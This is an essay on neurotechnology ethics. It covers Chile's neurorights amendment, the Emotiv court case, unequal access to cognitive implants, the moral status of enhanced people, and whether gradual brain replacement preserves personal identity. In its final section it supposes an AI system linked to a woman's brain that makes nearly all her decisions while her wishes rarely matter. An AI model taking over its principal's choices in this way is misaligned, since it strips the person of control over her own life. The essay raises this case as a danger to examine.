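A brain implant that is too weak to keep people level with AI could still put some people ahead of others. Yuste and Goering (2017) raised this worry in *Four ethical priorities for neurotechnologies and AI*, after a workshop of neuroscientists, doctors, ethicists and engineers at Columbia University. They called for international treaties to protect "neurorights", mainly people's control over their own identity and actions, and they wanted companies to keep brain data private unless the user opted in to sharing it. They mostly favoured restraint on augmentation. They expected pressure to adopt enhancing devices, unequal access to them and new kinds of discrimination, and they urged governments to limit which devices people could use and where.

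By 2021 the proposal had grown into a list of five rights. Yuste, Genser and Herrmann, in *It's Time for Neuro-Rights*, define them roughly as follows:

- identity, or control over one's own physical and mental integrity
- agency, or the freedom to think and to choose one's own actions
- mental privacy, or protection against the disclosure of one's thoughts
- fair access to mental augmentation, or a just distribution of the benefits of improved senses and mental capacities
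- protection from algorithmic bias in neurotechnology

A right of access would make a device more widely available, whereas a limit would keep it from everyone. Governments could do both by banning dangerous devices and distributing the rest. Yuste and colleagues do not explain what a just distribution would be. Giving everyone the same implant, subsidizing implants for the poor and giving priority to people with the weakest memories would all fit their definition.

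### What Chile enacted

Chile was the first country to protect brain activity in its constitution. Guido Girardi, a doctor and senator who had worked with Yuste since 2019, proposed the amendment with four other senators in October 2020. *Historia de la Ley N° 21.383* (Biblioteca del Congreso Nacional de Chile, 2024), the official record of the debate, reproduces their proposal, whose introduction lists all five rights and mentions Musk's hope of augmenting people with AI. The senators asked who would be able to increase their brain capacity and how society would deal with people whom technology had made more intelligent.

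They did not answer these questions, and their draft article did not address access. It would have forbidden anyone to use technology to "increase, decrease or disturb" a person's integrity without consent. That would have protected people from forced augmentation but would not have helped someone who wanted an implant and could not afford one.

Congress then replaced the draft with a more general text. *Neuroderechos en Chile* (Belisario, Villavicencio Miranda and Zúñiga Fajuri, 2026) attributes the change to the difficulty of defining words such as "mind" and "thought". The Senate passed the amendment's detailed text by 39 votes to none, and the Chamber of Deputies had one abstention and no votes against in its general vote.

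The final text, *Ley Núm. 21.383* (Diario Oficial de la República de Chile, 2021), adds two sentences to the constitution. Under the first, scientific and technological development must serve people and respect life and physical and mental integrity. The second requires legislation on the use of technology in people, with special protection for brain activity and the information that comes from it. Set against the five proposed rights, this gives:

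| Proposed right | What the amendment contains |
|---|---|
| Identity | Respect for mental integrity, which the constitution already protected |
| Agency | No mention |
| Mental privacy | Special protection for brain activity and information from it |
| Fair access to augmentation | No mention |
| Protection from bias | No mention |

Mental privacy therefore came closest to becoming law, and no provision on access was enacted. The amendment requires Congress to regulate the "conditions" for using technology in people, so Congress could still pass a statute about access, but it is not required to. A companion bill that would fill in the details has been pending since 2020, and Belisario and colleagues think Congress is unlikely to revive it.

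A Costa Rican bill, *Expediente N.° 24.419* (2026), goes further on this point. It would make the health ministry responsible for protecting access without discrimination and the privacy of neural data, but it would not settle how much the state had to pay for.

### The Emotiv case

Girardi also brought the first case under the amendment. He had bought an Insight from the American company Emotiv, a headset that records the brain's electrical activity. His free licence did not let him export his recordings, which Emotiv stored in its cloud. He asked the courts to make Emotiv delete his data, change its privacy policy and stop selling the headset in Chile until it had done so. Emotiv replied that he had agreed to its terms and could withdraw his consent. It also argued that the data it kept for research was anonymous and therefore only statistics.

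The Supreme Court ruled for Girardi on 9 August 2023, overturning a lower court's decision. It held that Chilean law requires express and specific consent for research, and that buying a headset does not provide it. The court found violations of Girardi's rights to integrity and privacy and ordered Emotiv to delete his data. It also told the public health institute and the customs service to assess the headset. It did not order the privacy policy changes or the halt to sales that Girardi had requested.

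The ruling left much unclear. The health institute had already told the courts that the Insight needed no authorisation, and Belisario and colleagues complain that the judges gave no legal basis for involving it. Stanford Law School's *Even Chile's Neurorights Leave Inferred Mental Data in a Gray Zone* notes that the court dealt clearly with stored recordings but less clearly with other matters, such as the performance scores and "mental commands" that Emotiv's software produces from the recordings.

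Augmentation did not come up in the case, but Girardi's complaint hints at how inequality might arise in this market. He could not export his recordings because he had not paid for the full licence.

### Whether new rights duplicate old ones

Belisario and colleagues argue that the amendment was unnecessary. A machine that could read thoughts would threaten the right to privacy, they say, but it would not create a new right, just as a new weapon does not change the right to life. Chile's constitution already protected privacy and mental integrity, and ordinary laws covered sensitive personal data and consent to research and treatment. In their view, judges should apply these existing protections to new technology.

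The Emotiv case doesn't show who is right. The Supreme Court cited the amendment, but it also relied on the older right to privacy and a 2006 law about research, which might have been enough without it. The lower court could also have applied the amendment, but it rejected Girardi's claim.

New legislation can also do harm. Belisario and colleagues report criticism that the companion bill would ban brain-computer interfaces for patients who cannot consent, some of whom may need one to communicate at all. They also warn that the bill's definition of neurotechnology is broad enough to obstruct deep brain stimulation.

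The objection that neurorights duplicate existing rights is much stronger for privacy than for access to enhancement. Intxaurtieta Zubizarreta, in *Privacidad mental y equidad en la aumentación cognitiva*, derives both from interests the law has long recognised, privacy of thought and equality between people. The Chilean senators also cited the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which includes a right to share in the benefits of science. But that right is too general to settle whether a government must pay for a healthy person's memory implant. A more specific right could settle this, but if it required the government to pay, the money might have to come from treating patients.

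### What UNESCO recommends

In November 2025, UNESCO adopted a non-binding Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology. It separates therapeutic uses from enhancement, according to Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics*. A UNESCO brochure describes enhancement as improving mental or physical capacities beyond what is therapeutically necessary. This definition is broader than Erler and Müller's because it would cover an implant that gave average memory to a healthy person with a poor one.

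Smedley (2025), writing for the UK's national commission for UNESCO, says the organization wants governments to keep neurotechnology inclusive and affordable. CADE's *UNESCO adopts first global ethical framework for neurotechnology* describes the aim more narrowly as equitable access to therapeutic technologies. Putting patients first makes sense while no implant has clearly improved a healthy person's thinking. If one ever does, healthy people's access would depend on the market under a guarantee that covers only treatment.

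UNESCO is stricter about children because their brains are still developing. Smedley writes that UNESCO "advises against non-therapeutic use" for them, whereas CADE writes that it calls for bans. In Chile, a committee of the Chamber of Deputies gave general approval in 2026 to a bill that would protect minors' brain activity online, according to CNN Chile's *¿Fin a la adicción a las redes sociales?*.

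### Being ahead and being better off

Some benefits of enhancement depend on being ahead of other people. If an implant raises one applicant's exam mark, she may take a university place that someone else would have had. If all the applicants get the same implant, there are no more places than before, and they have had brain surgery without improving their chances of getting one.

Other benefits do not depend on rank. A grandmother who can remember her grandchildren's names gains just as much if her neighbours can remember theirs. Some benefits reach people without an implant, for example when an enhanced researcher finds a cure. The same device may bring both kinds of benefit. A surgeon with a better memory might beat a colleague to a promotion and make fewer mistakes with patients.

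This affects whether fair access is the right goal. Wider access is clearly good when everyone can share the benefit. When people want an implant only to get ahead, giving it to everyone removes the advantage but leaves the cost and the risk, so a limit of the kind Yuste and Goering proposed in 2017 would serve them better. A government would have to estimate how much of the benefit can be shared and how much is only an advantage over others, and companies would have an incentive to emphasize the shared part.

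### How the gap could grow or close

Several things could narrow a gap between enhanced and unenhanced people. The memory implants tested so far have helped people with poor memories most, so they would tend to reduce differences in memory if everyone had one. Prices may fall as production grows. The first users also take the greatest risks, and they may end up with an outdated implant or, like Rita Leggett, find that the manufacturer has run out of money.

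But brain implants may not become cheap in the way phones did, because even as chips get cheaper to make, each patient still needs an operation and years of medical care. Yuste and Goering expected ordinary consumers to buy neurotechnology only if it needed no surgery, carried very little risk and cost far less than current procedures. So far, the devices that meet these conditions record much less detail than implants.

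A company could also lower the price in exchange for users' neural data. Poorer users would get the device but give up more of their privacy. Yuste and Goering wanted strict limits on selling neural data and on letting companies pay people to have activity written into their brains. They compared these limits to the American law against selling organs. Such limits would protect people from a bad bargain, but they might also exclude some who could not otherwise afford the device.

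The early users' advantage could also grow because abilities help people acquire more abilities. Someone who learns faster this year starts next year knowing more, and may earn enough to buy the next model of the device.

#### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose Maya and Tom each earn 100 units a year, and their pay normally grows by 2% a year. An implant that speeds up learning would raise that growth to 5%. It costs 400 units at first, and the price halves every three years. Maya's parents buy her one immediately. Tom waits until it costs no more than a fifth of his annual pay, which happens in year 12, when the price has fallen to 25 units and he earns 127.

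While Tom waits, Maya's pay grows 1.05/1.02 times as fast as his each year. After *n* years of waiting, her lead is therefore:

(1.05 / 1.02)ⁿ − 1

| Year | Maya's pay | Tom's pay | Maya's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 0% |
| 6 | 134 | 113 | 19% |
| 12 | 180 | 127 | 42% |
| 24 | 323 | 228 | 42% |

For a device like this, how long people wait matters more than whether everyone eventually gets one. By the time Tom buys his implant in year 12, the price has fallen by almost 94%, but he never catches up with Maya. Both then grow at 5% a year, so her lead stays at 42%, and the gap in units widens from 53 in year 12 to 95 in year 24. If the government had bought Tom an implant in year 4, her lead would have stayed at 12%.

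The result depends heavily on the assumption that the implant raises the growth rate of pay. If it instead raised pay once, by 42%, and left growth at 2%, Maya would be 42% ahead from the start, but Tom would catch up as soon as he bought an implant. He would also catch up if Maya's faster growth ended at some natural limit and his continued until he reached it too. Nobody knows which pattern a real cognitive implant would follow.

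Tom still gains a lot from the implant, earning 228 units in year 24 instead of 161. He is much better off when he buys medicine or books, because what he can buy depends on his own pay. But if he and Maya both want the last house on a street, she can outbid him, which she could not have done when they started.

### Employers and armies

An employer could make implants nearly compulsory without ordering anyone to have one. If a firm promotes its fastest workers and a few of them get implants, the rest must do the same or give up hope of promotion. Once everyone has an implant, promotions are as scarce as before. All the workers might have preferred a ban on implants, but no single worker can bring one about by refusing an implant.

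According to Smedley, UNESCO warns against using neurotechnology to monitor workers' productivity or profile them, and stresses explicit consent. But consent does little to protect someone who would lose their job by refusing. The article the Chilean senators first drafted had the same weakness, because a worker who signed a form under that pressure would have consented. A law could forbid employers to ask about implants, much as American law forbids them to ask for genetic information. But a firm that paid more for better work would still reward workers whose implants improved their work.

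Pressure to enhance people could be stronger in armies, because soldiers have to obey orders and governments fear falling behind their enemies. Yuste and Goering foresaw an arms race in augmentation, and reported that staff at two American defence and intelligence research agencies had discussed giving soldiers and analysts enhanced mental abilities, for combat and for making sense of large amounts of data. Each country might prefer that no country enhanced its soldiers, but still enhance its own in case the others did.

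The technology has lagged behind the plans. In 2017 one of these agencies, DARPA, began a project that aimed to win approval within four years for a wireless implant that would have a million electrodes and could stimulate up to 100,000 chosen neurons. Neuralink's implant, still in trials nine years later, has just over a thousand electrodes.

Yuste and Goering recommend strict regulation of military neurotechnology and say that any moratorium should apply worldwide, under a commission led by the United Nations. They cite as a precedent the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. But the Protocol did not ban possessing them, and many countries kept large stocks for decades. Enhancement might be even harder to police. Inspectors could find an implant with a scan, but they could hardly tell whether a soldier had trained with a stimulating headset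 the year before. Doctors would also use much of the same equipment to treat patients, so a country could not prove its good faith by giving that equipment up.

### Parents' choices for children

Parents could face the same pressure as workers, but their children would be the ones to undergo surgery. Many already pay for tutors because other parents do. If Maya's parents bought her an implant when she was six, Tom's parents might feel that waiting until he could decide for himself would permanently harm him.

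There has been a similar debate about genes. *Genetic Enhancement and Parental Obligation* describes an argument that prospective parents can no longer avoid decisions that affect their children's innate characteristics, because once a test or treatment exists, declining it is also a choice. But parents can leave a decision about implants, unlike one about genes, until the child is old enough to make it.

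A child who waits for a device loses out if its advantage compounds or if young brains adapt to it better. But a child who gets one early might need several operations as she grows, and would have to live with whatever the device did to her developing brain. She could also resent an ability her parents chose for her. These are good reasons to wait while nobody knows how large the benefit would be.

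A ban on non-therapeutic use in children would help parents who wanted to wait, because their children would not fall behind in the meantime. Wealthy families might evade it by going abroad, and families would argue about what counts as therapy, since a diagnosis of poor memory would become much more valuable. An imperfect ban could still relieve most of the pressure on parents, as long as few of their children's classmates had implants.

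### Whether the enhanced would outrank everyone else

The gap discussed so far is in what people can do and what they can buy. A deeper worry is that people with much greater mental capacities might also have a higher moral status, so their interests would rightly count for more than other people's.

The philosopher Allen Buchanan argues against this in *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009). He starts from the idea that persons have full moral status because they can respond to reasons and hold one another accountable. Anyone who has enough of this capacity has the same status as everyone else who does. Personhood is thus a threshold, like the pass mark in a driving test, where a brilliant driver and a fairly good one get the same licence. We already treat people this way, since nobody thinks a genius has a stronger right to life than a person of average intelligence.

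On this view, enhancement could raise a being's moral status up to the threshold for personhood. If scientists gave a chimpanzee the ability to reason about what it ought to do, it would become a person. But enhancing someone who is already a person would only take them further above the threshold. Buchanan sees no higher status for them to reach, and anyone who believes in one ought to explain what would confer it. Thinking faster or remembering more would not be enough, because people already differ in these ways without differing in status.

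Nicholas Agar, another philosopher, replied in 2013 that if a higher status exists, we should expect to be unable to describe it. If status depends on mental capacities, beings who lack a capacity will be unable to describe it properly. A chimpanzee cannot explain what moral reasoning is, but that doesn't mean there is no such thing. Humans may be similarly unable to describe the capacities of "post-persons", whose status would be higher than ours.

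This removes one reason for denying that post-persons are possible, but it does not show that they are. Stones have no moral status, animals that can feel have some, and persons have more, and Agar infers from this pattern that there are probably further steps above persons. But the pattern is very short and may end with persons. Once beings can recognise each other's claims and answer for how they treat each other, it isn't obvious what a further step would add. Buchanan's threshold is also open to question, because he accepts that mental capacities made the difference between animals and persons and must explain why they could never do so again.

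Agar argues that it would be wrong even to risk creating post-persons, because unenhanced people would suffer for it. We experiment on animals to find treatments for people, and many of us think this is justified because people matter more. Post-persons could have an equally good justification for sacrificing us. Their kindness might not protect us, because a perfectly fair judge might side with them if their interests really did count for more. Agar thinks that we have no duty to create beings with such great moral needs, and that we avoid the conflict by not creating them.

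#### One dose of a drug

Suppose Rosa, who is unenhanced, and Karl, who is greatly enhanced, have the same fatal illness. They are the same age and would live equally long if cured. The hospital has only one dose of the cure.

Rosa and Karl have equal claims on Buchanan's view, so the doctors could fairly toss a coin. If Agar is right that post-persons are possible, and Karl is one, Karl has the stronger claim and should get the dose. Rosa, who may never have been offered the same enhancement, would then die because other people had enhanced Karl, which is the wrong Agar wants to prevent.

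The disagreement affects whether someone may be killed, as well as who is treated first. Suppose Rosa has already taken the only dose, and the doctors could save Karl by killing her and extracting the drug from her blood. Buchanan's view rules this out, because her right not to be killed is as strong as Karl's. On Agar's view it might be permissible, as killing an animal to save a person might be.

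The case also shows a practical problem with Agar's argument. If ordinary people cannot describe what makes someone a post-person, Rosa's doctors cannot check whether Karl is one. They could only take his word for it, and he has a strong interest in the answer. Powerful groups have often claimed a higher status than the people they ruled. Even someone who thinks post-persons are possible has reason to want institutions that treat Karl and Rosa as equals.

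Another approach does without levels of status altogether. The interests of every being that can feel count, and differences in how we treat them depend on what each stands to gain or lose. Rosa and Karl would again be equal in the original case. But equal status would not guarantee that unenhanced people do as well as enhanced people when their interests conflict. If Karl could live for another 300 years because of his enhancements, and Rosa for another 40, he would have more to lose, and the doctors might have to favour him.

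#### People below the threshold

A further objection applies to both Buchanan and Agar. If mental capacities determine moral status, some people with severe cognitive disabilities may lack full status, a conclusion most people reject. Jeff McMahan's *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement* (2009) discusses the common belief that these people are as inviolable as anyone else, meaning that others may not sacrifice them for someone's benefit. Some philosophers have used this belief to argue that our treatment of animals is inconsistent, since some animals have similar capacities.

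If the common belief is right, inviolability does not depend on how well a person reasons, so improving Karl's reasoning would not give him more of it. This supports Buchanan's conclusion but undermines his reason for it. Those who accept the belief still need to say what inviolability does depend on. If it depends only on being human, that may seem unfair to animals with the same abilities.

### Equal status and unequal power

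Buchanan thinks greatly unequal abilities could threaten political equality even if everyone kept the same moral status. Societies already limit some people's rights because they judge them unable to use those rights competently. Children, for example, have the same moral status as adults but cannot vote or sign most contracts. Enhanced people might come to see unenhanced adults in a similar way, and sincerely believe that limiting their rights protected them.

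What counts as competence depends partly on how difficult a society makes everyday tasks. Someone who cannot read can manage well in a farming village but needs help in a city full of forms. Even enhanced people who looked down on no one might design laws, jobs and financial products for minds like their own. An adult whose abilities had not changed could then become unable to look after her own affairs.

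Modern democracies have a partial defence because they set a low threshold for competence to vote. A professor of economics gets one vote, like everyone else. But this has not always been so, and in 1861 the philosopher John Stuart Mill proposed giving educated people extra votes. Tests of competence are also easy to abuse. Southern US states used literacy tests to keep Black citizens from voting until Congress stopped the practice in 1965.

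Formal equality may not be enough either. Unenhanced citizens could keep their votes but have no realistic chance of winning office, and be unable to follow the arguments or notice when an enhanced official misled them. People already depend on experts for much of this and cope by comparing experts who disagree. That works less well if all the experts belong to a group whose interests differ from the public's.

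Fair access to augmentation would help people who want an implant and cannot afford one, but not those who refuse one because they fear surgery, distrust the manufacturer or like their minds as they are. Those people would need a guarantee that they can remain unenhanced without losing their vote, their right to run their own affairs or their chance of an ordinary job. None of the five neurorights clearly provides this. A government could support it by requiring tax forms, ballot papers and employment contracts to be written so that an unenhanced adult can understand them.

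## Replacing a brain part by part and whether the person survives

Bostrom argued that an implant able to match AI would have to take over most of what the brain does, and a person who chose one might not survive the change.

Philosophers have explored this possibility with a thought experiment in which artificial parts gradually replace a brain. The best-known version comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec's book *Mind Children* (1988). As Moravec (1989) tells it in *After Life*, a robot surgeon opens the skull of a fully awake patient, scans the top few millimetres of her brain and writes a program that behaves as that layer does. The patient tests the program by holding down a button, which makes electrodes override the tissue and feed the program's output to the rest of her brain. If she notices no difference, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the layer and starts on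 the next. Eventually her skull is empty and a computer does everything her brain used to do. Her old body dies, and the surgeon connects the computer to a robot body.

Moravec wanted people to take a full part in a world of superintelligent machines. A patient whose brain had been replaced by a program could run it a thousand times faster, so she would not face the speed limit that holds back ordinary implants.

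David Chalmers describes a finer-grained version in *Mind Uploading* (2014), an excerpt from a 2010 paper. Tiny devices attach themselves to single neurons, learn to imitate them and then replace them. Nobody can do this, and it may be impossible. The physicist Roger Penrose, who reviewed Moravec's book for The New York Review of Books in 1990, thinks conscious brains do things that no computer can imitate. If he is right, the operation would fail. The arguments below assume that it works, so the patient behaves exactly as she would have without it.

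### Replacing a brain and adding to one

Most proposals for merging with AI do not involve replacing parts of the brain. Musk's digital layer would be added to an intact brain, and Neuralink's threads record from neurons without replacing them. *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* (2024) treats gradual replacement of the nervous system as a later and much more radical stage of enhancement.

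Replacement and addition can be combined. *Could You Merge With AI?* (Turner and Schneider, 2020) describes an imaginary shop that sells a package called Merge, which improves all of a customer's mental functions and moves them to the cloud over five years. The risk of replacement is that it removes tissue that may be essential to the person. Addition keeps that tissue but may leave it with less and less to do.

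### Four views of what survival takes

Most philosophers writing on personal persistence since the early twentieth century favour some form of **psychological continuity**, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity*. On this view, a future being is you if it inherits your memories, beliefs, preferences and other mental features in the right way. Requiring direct memory would be too strict, because an old woman may remember her career as a lawyer but not the library fine she paid as a student, even though she still remembered the fine when she was a lawyer. She is the same person as the student because a chain of overlapping connections links them.

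The philosopher Eric Olson defends the view that each of us is a living organism. This view fits the ordinary belief that we were once foetuses, which had no memories or beliefs to pass on. It also implies that if surgeons moved your brain into another head, you would stay behind without a brain, much as you would stay behind without a liver if they moved your liver. Most people find that hard to believe.

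Others think survival depends on the **continuity of the brain or of consciousness**. These usually go together, but if artificial parts can support experience, a person might lose every neuron through gradual replacement while keeping an unbroken stream of experience.

Derek Parfit argued that identity is not what matters in survival. Suppose surgeons put the two halves of your brain into two different heads, and both patients wake up with your memories and character. They are two people, so they cannot both be you, and neither has a better claim to be you. Parfit concluded that you would no longer exist, but that this would be no worse for you than surviving. In his view, you have reason to want someone in the future to be psychologically connected or continuous with you, whether or not that person is you.

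Philosophers remain divided. In a 2009 survey of 931 of them, which Chalmers cites, 34% leaned towards a psychological view of personal identity and 17% towards a biological one. Respondents also considered a machine that destroys a person and builds an exact duplicate from new matter, which 38% regarded as survival and 31% as death.

### The same operation on each view

Suppose surgeons replace Dave's neurons with artificial parts while the rest of his body stays alive. At the first stage they have replaced 1% of his brain, and at the second, half. At the third they have replaced all of it. They have kept the old neurons alive, however, and they reassemble them in their original arrangement in another body. The whole operation takes a day, so the stored neurons do not miss years of his life.

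| View | Small implant | Half the brain | Full replacement, old brain rebuilt elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological continuity | Dave survives | Dave survives | Two people continue his mental life; on the usual version, neither is Dave |
| Living organism | Dave survives | Dave survives | Dave is the one in his old body |
| Same brain | Dave survives | Unclear | Dave is probably the one with the rebuilt brain |
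| Same stream of consciousness | Dave survives | Dave survives | Dave is the one with the artificial brain |
| Parfit | What matters continues | What matters continues | What matters continues in both people |

The entries for psychological continuity, consciousness and Parfit assume that the artificial parts support experience. If the parts don't, the man with the artificial brain may not be a person.

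Surgeons sometimes remove an entire hemisphere of the brain to treat severe epilepsy, and nobody thinks this kills the patient. These operations are a hard case for the view that survival requires the same brain. If half a brain is enough for those patients, it should be enough for Dave. But if surgeons go on to replace most of Dave's remaining half, someone who holds this view has to say how little of the original brain is enough.

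At the third stage, the psychological continuity view faces the problem of the divided brain. Its defenders usually add that you survive only if nobody else is also continuous with you. Dave would then have survived the loss of all his neurons but died when a technician in another room put them back together. If the technician had thrown them away, Dave would have lived. Olson, in *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism*, objects that this rule is arbitrary, because rebuilding the old brain does nothing to the man in the next room. Alternatively, two people shared Dave's body all along and the operation separated them. This avoids the sudden death, but it makes the number of people in a room depend on what surgeons do later.

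Olson's own view implies that Dave survives, because his body never stops living. The answer is less clear if the replaced parts include the brainstem, which keeps the body breathing. In Moravec's version, the old body dies, so on Olson's view the patient dies too, even if the robot is convinced that it used to be her.

The brain view implies that Dave is the man with the rebuilt brain, if a brain can survive being taken apart and put back together, as a watch can. The consciousness view implies that he is the man whose experience was never interrupted. Parfit would not need to choose, since both men have what Dave had reason to care about. That would help Dave face the operation, but a court would still have to decide which man owned his house.

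### Fading and dancing qualia

Several of these answers depend on whether artificial parts can support experience. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995), Chalmers uses gradual replacement to argue that they can. Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the way red looks.

To argue that a silicon copy of his brain would be conscious, Chalmers first supposes that it would feel nothing. If surgeons turned his brain into the copy one neuron at a time, his experience would then have to disappear at some point. If it vanished all at once, replacing a single neuron would end all of his experience, and swapping that neuron back and forth would switch the experience on and off. Chalmers finds this extremely unlikely.

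The alternative is that experience fades. Chalmers imagines Joe, whose brain is partly silicon, at a basketball game. Joe sees the bright red uniforms as pale pink, and feels a slight twinge where Chalmers would have a throbbing headache. But each new part does exactly what the old one did, so Joe still calls the uniforms bright red and complains about his head. He is rational and attentive but wrong about nearly everything he is feeling. Chalmers thinks it much more plausible that Joe's experience has not changed at all.

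The philosopher John Searle suggested that Joe might know he was going blind and want to cry out, but be unable to, and instead hear his own voice calmly describe a red object. Chalmers answers that nothing in Joe's brain could produce this horror, because the remaining neurons work as they always did and the chips do the same job as the neurons they replaced.

Even if the fading argument is right, silicon might still produce different experiences, such as blue in place of red, so Chalmers adds a second argument. He imagines surgeons installing a silicon backup for one small circuit in his brain, with a switch between the two. If silicon changed the colour, flipping the switch back and forth would make an apple on his desk look red, then blue, then red again, and he would notice nothing even while staring at it. He limits the circuit to about a tenth of the brain, because switching half of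 it might create a new person, who would have no earlier colour to compare.

Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, replies that this is not absurd. If the signals passing from the back of the brain to the front are exactly the same, introspection could well miss a real change. Mogensen (2025) notes in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that Chalmers later considered the fading argument the stronger of the two.

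Mogensen also gives the strongest reply to the fading argument. Suppose consciousness is a pattern of activity in a living brain specifically, just as water is H₂O and not just any clear liquid. As chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less and less clear that it is still brain activity. Mogensen compares this to a bronze statue of Aristotle that is replaced with gold a speck at a time. At some point it is unclear whether there is still a bronze of Aristotle, but there is never a bronze of anyone else. Likewise, Joe never has a pale pink experience. He sees bright red at first, then there is no fact about whether he still sees bright red or feels nothing, and finally he feels nothing. At no stage is he clearly conscious and badly mistaken about what he feels.

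Mogensen uses a second comparison to argue that a sharp cut-off, if there has to be one, would be less mysterious than Chalmers thinks. Someone writes a sentence about bright yellow socks again and again, pressing more lightly each time. The writing gets fainter, but the socks it describes stay bright yellow until there is no sentence left to read. Experience might likewise stay vivid until it suddenly ends.

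The reply needs two controversial assumptions. One is that there can be borderline cases of consciousness, which Chalmers doubts, though it is hard to see how consciousness evolved gradually without them. The other is that experience depends on the whole pattern. Otherwise, replacing only Joe's visual neurons might leave him blind without his noticing, while his hearing stayed normal. Mogensen shows that someone can deny that silicon is conscious without having to accept Joe's strange condition. But he gives no independent reason to think that neurons are special, so Chalmers's argument is still some evidence that silicon can be conscious, though a patient deciding whether to have her brain replaced would want better evidence.

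### From the same experience to the same person

Even if experience continued, it might belong to someone else. Chalmers points out that a perfect twin would have the same kind of experiences as him, but if someone killed him, the twin's survival would be little comfort.

He therefore gives a separate argument about identity. Suppose surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain each month. Dave surely survives the first month, and no later month seems any more dangerous than the first. If he is the same person from each month to the next, he is the same person after all 100 months.

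One objection is that the same form of argument would prove that a heap of sand is still a heap after nearly every grain is gone. Perhaps Dave survives a little less each month. Chalmers answers that the matter in everyone's brain changes over the years, so ordinary life would be killing us slowly too. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks survival requires the same atoms. It is weaker against someone who thinks survival requires living tissue, because the body replaces living matter with more living matter, while Dave's surgeons replace it with nonliving parts.

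The argument may also imply that Dave would survive instant replacement, which is harder to accept. If he survives a replacement that takes 100 months, he should survive one that takes an hour, then a second, then no time at all. Instant replacement is hard to distinguish from destroying him and switching on a copy, yet if the surgeons made the copy without harming him, most people would say that he was the original and the copy was someone new. Chalmers thinks the best way to resist the argument's extension to instant replacement is to hold that the intermediate stages are what allow the person to survive. He is fairly confident that people would survive gradual replacement, but he would hesitate to undergo an instant one.

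### Schneider's warning

The philosopher Susan Schneider argues in *Artificial You* (2019) that people who merge with AI might end their own lives without knowing it. In an extract published by Nautilus, she starts from the idea of an essential property, one that a thing must have for as long as it exists. If your brain is essential to you, replacing it kills you, and if your overall psychology is essential, changing it too much may kill you too. Philosophers do not agree on which properties are essential, so anyone who buys a radical enhancement takes a risk that nobody can estimate.

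She mainly argues against the view, common among enthusiasts for uploading, that a person is a pattern of information. She discusses Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*, in which Jake Sullivan, who has a fatal brain condition, pays a company to copy his mind into an android. He expects to wake up in the new body but wakes up in the scanner, still ill, while the android leaves with his legal identity. The man and the android both have Jake's pattern, so having the pattern cannot be enough to make someone Jake.

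Schneider considers adding to the pattern view a requirement that a person follow a continuous path through space and time. The android would then not be Jake, since it did not travel from the scanner to its body. This is a strong objection to copying but a weaker one to gradual replacement, because Dave's brain stays inside his skull throughout the operation. He would survive on a view that required both the pattern and a continuous path.

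It is hard to check either whether the person has survived or whether they are still conscious. Turner and Schneider point out that an enhanced person would remember the customer's life and sincerely claim to be the customer, whether or not this was true. They are more hopeful about testing for consciousness. Doctors could replace a small part of a patient's brain with a chip and ask whether any experience had gone missing. But if the chip imitated the neurons perfectly, the patient would report no change even if there had been one, just as Joe would. The test could detect chips whose failures affect behaviour, but it could not settle the dispute between Chalmers and Mogensen.

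Turner and Schneider want regulators to make sellers tell customers about the dispute over identity, much as clinics offer counselling before a genetic test. They also provisionally advise against chips that replace brain tissue and prefer biological enhancements. This advice seems reasonable for a healthy person with a lot to lose, but someone whose brain is dying might sensibly take the risk.

### Whether growing up is just as drastic

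A natural answer to Schneider is that ordinary life also changes people greatly. A woman of 40 has few of the beliefs, abilities or interests she had at six, and nobody thinks the child died. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that calling someone "a different person" normally means that the same individual has changed a lot. Chalmers applies the point to enhancement. He thinks he would survive if engineers overhauled his mind one component at a time, even if he ended up with a completely different kind of mind, as long as each stage was reasonably continuous with the one before.

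Suppose a person keeps 90% of her psychological connections to her earlier self each year. After 30 years she keeps about 4% (0.9³⁰). If an enhancement lowers the yearly figure to 60%, she keeps about 5% after six years (0.6⁶). If she survives the slow change over 30 years, it is hard to see why the same amount of change over six years should be death, since the chain of connections is unbroken in both cases. Parfit would add that the connections themselves matter too, so she might have less reason to care about her future self in six years than other people have to care about theirs.

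The comparison with growing up therefore largely answers the worry about gradual psychological change, but not the worry about replacement. A child who grows up keeps the same living body, most of the same neurons and a chain of memories, so she survives on nearly every view. Dave keeps the chain of memories but loses his neurons. Adding an AI system beside an intact brain leaves the neurons in place, which makes it more like growing up, so Schneider's warning applies less strongly to it.

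### A brain that no longer decides anything

Adding AI to an intact brain carries a separate danger, which is that parts of the brain may keep working but no longer control anything. Theories of survival are poorly suited to detecting this. At one point in Moravec's operation, the program has taken over from a layer of brain but the surgeon has not yet removed the tissue. The neurons still receive signals and respond to them, but their responses have no effect. Chalmers's switch also leaves a working circuit disconnected from everything it used to control.

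If the surgeon did this to the whole brain and left it in place, the patient would still see, hear and form intentions. She might not notice anything wrong at first, because the program would make the same choices as she does, and her hand would move when she decided to move it. If the program began to choose differently, she would find her body acting on decisions she had not made.

A merger could reach much the same result without cutting any connection. Suppose Nadia has an AI system linked to her healthy brain. It receives what she sees, plans her work, answers her letters and manages her money. Her wishes affect its choice only when its two best options are equally good, so it hardly matters which one it takes. This happens once in 10,000 decisions, so if the system makes 1,000 decisions a day, she affects one about every ten days.

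Nadia survives on every view in the table. Her body is alive, her brain is intact, her experience continues, and her memories and character continue from day to day. Her survival is more secure than Dave's was when he had lost half his brain. But almost everything done in her name would have turned out the same if she had chosen differently, so she is not the relevant agent.

One could object that Nadia is now the whole combined system. It has her memories and acts on them, and if the extended mind argument is right, the parts outside her brain may be part of her too. On this view she makes 1,000 decisions a day and has more influence than ever. Psychological continuity doesn't clearly rule this out, because both the brain and the larger system carry on her mental life. But calling the whole system "Nadia" doesn't give her brain any more influence over those decisions, just as someone who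 owns one share in 10,000 doesn't become powerful because the company is. To find out whether the woman who agreed to the merger still matters, we have to ask what would have changed if her own deliberation had gone differently.

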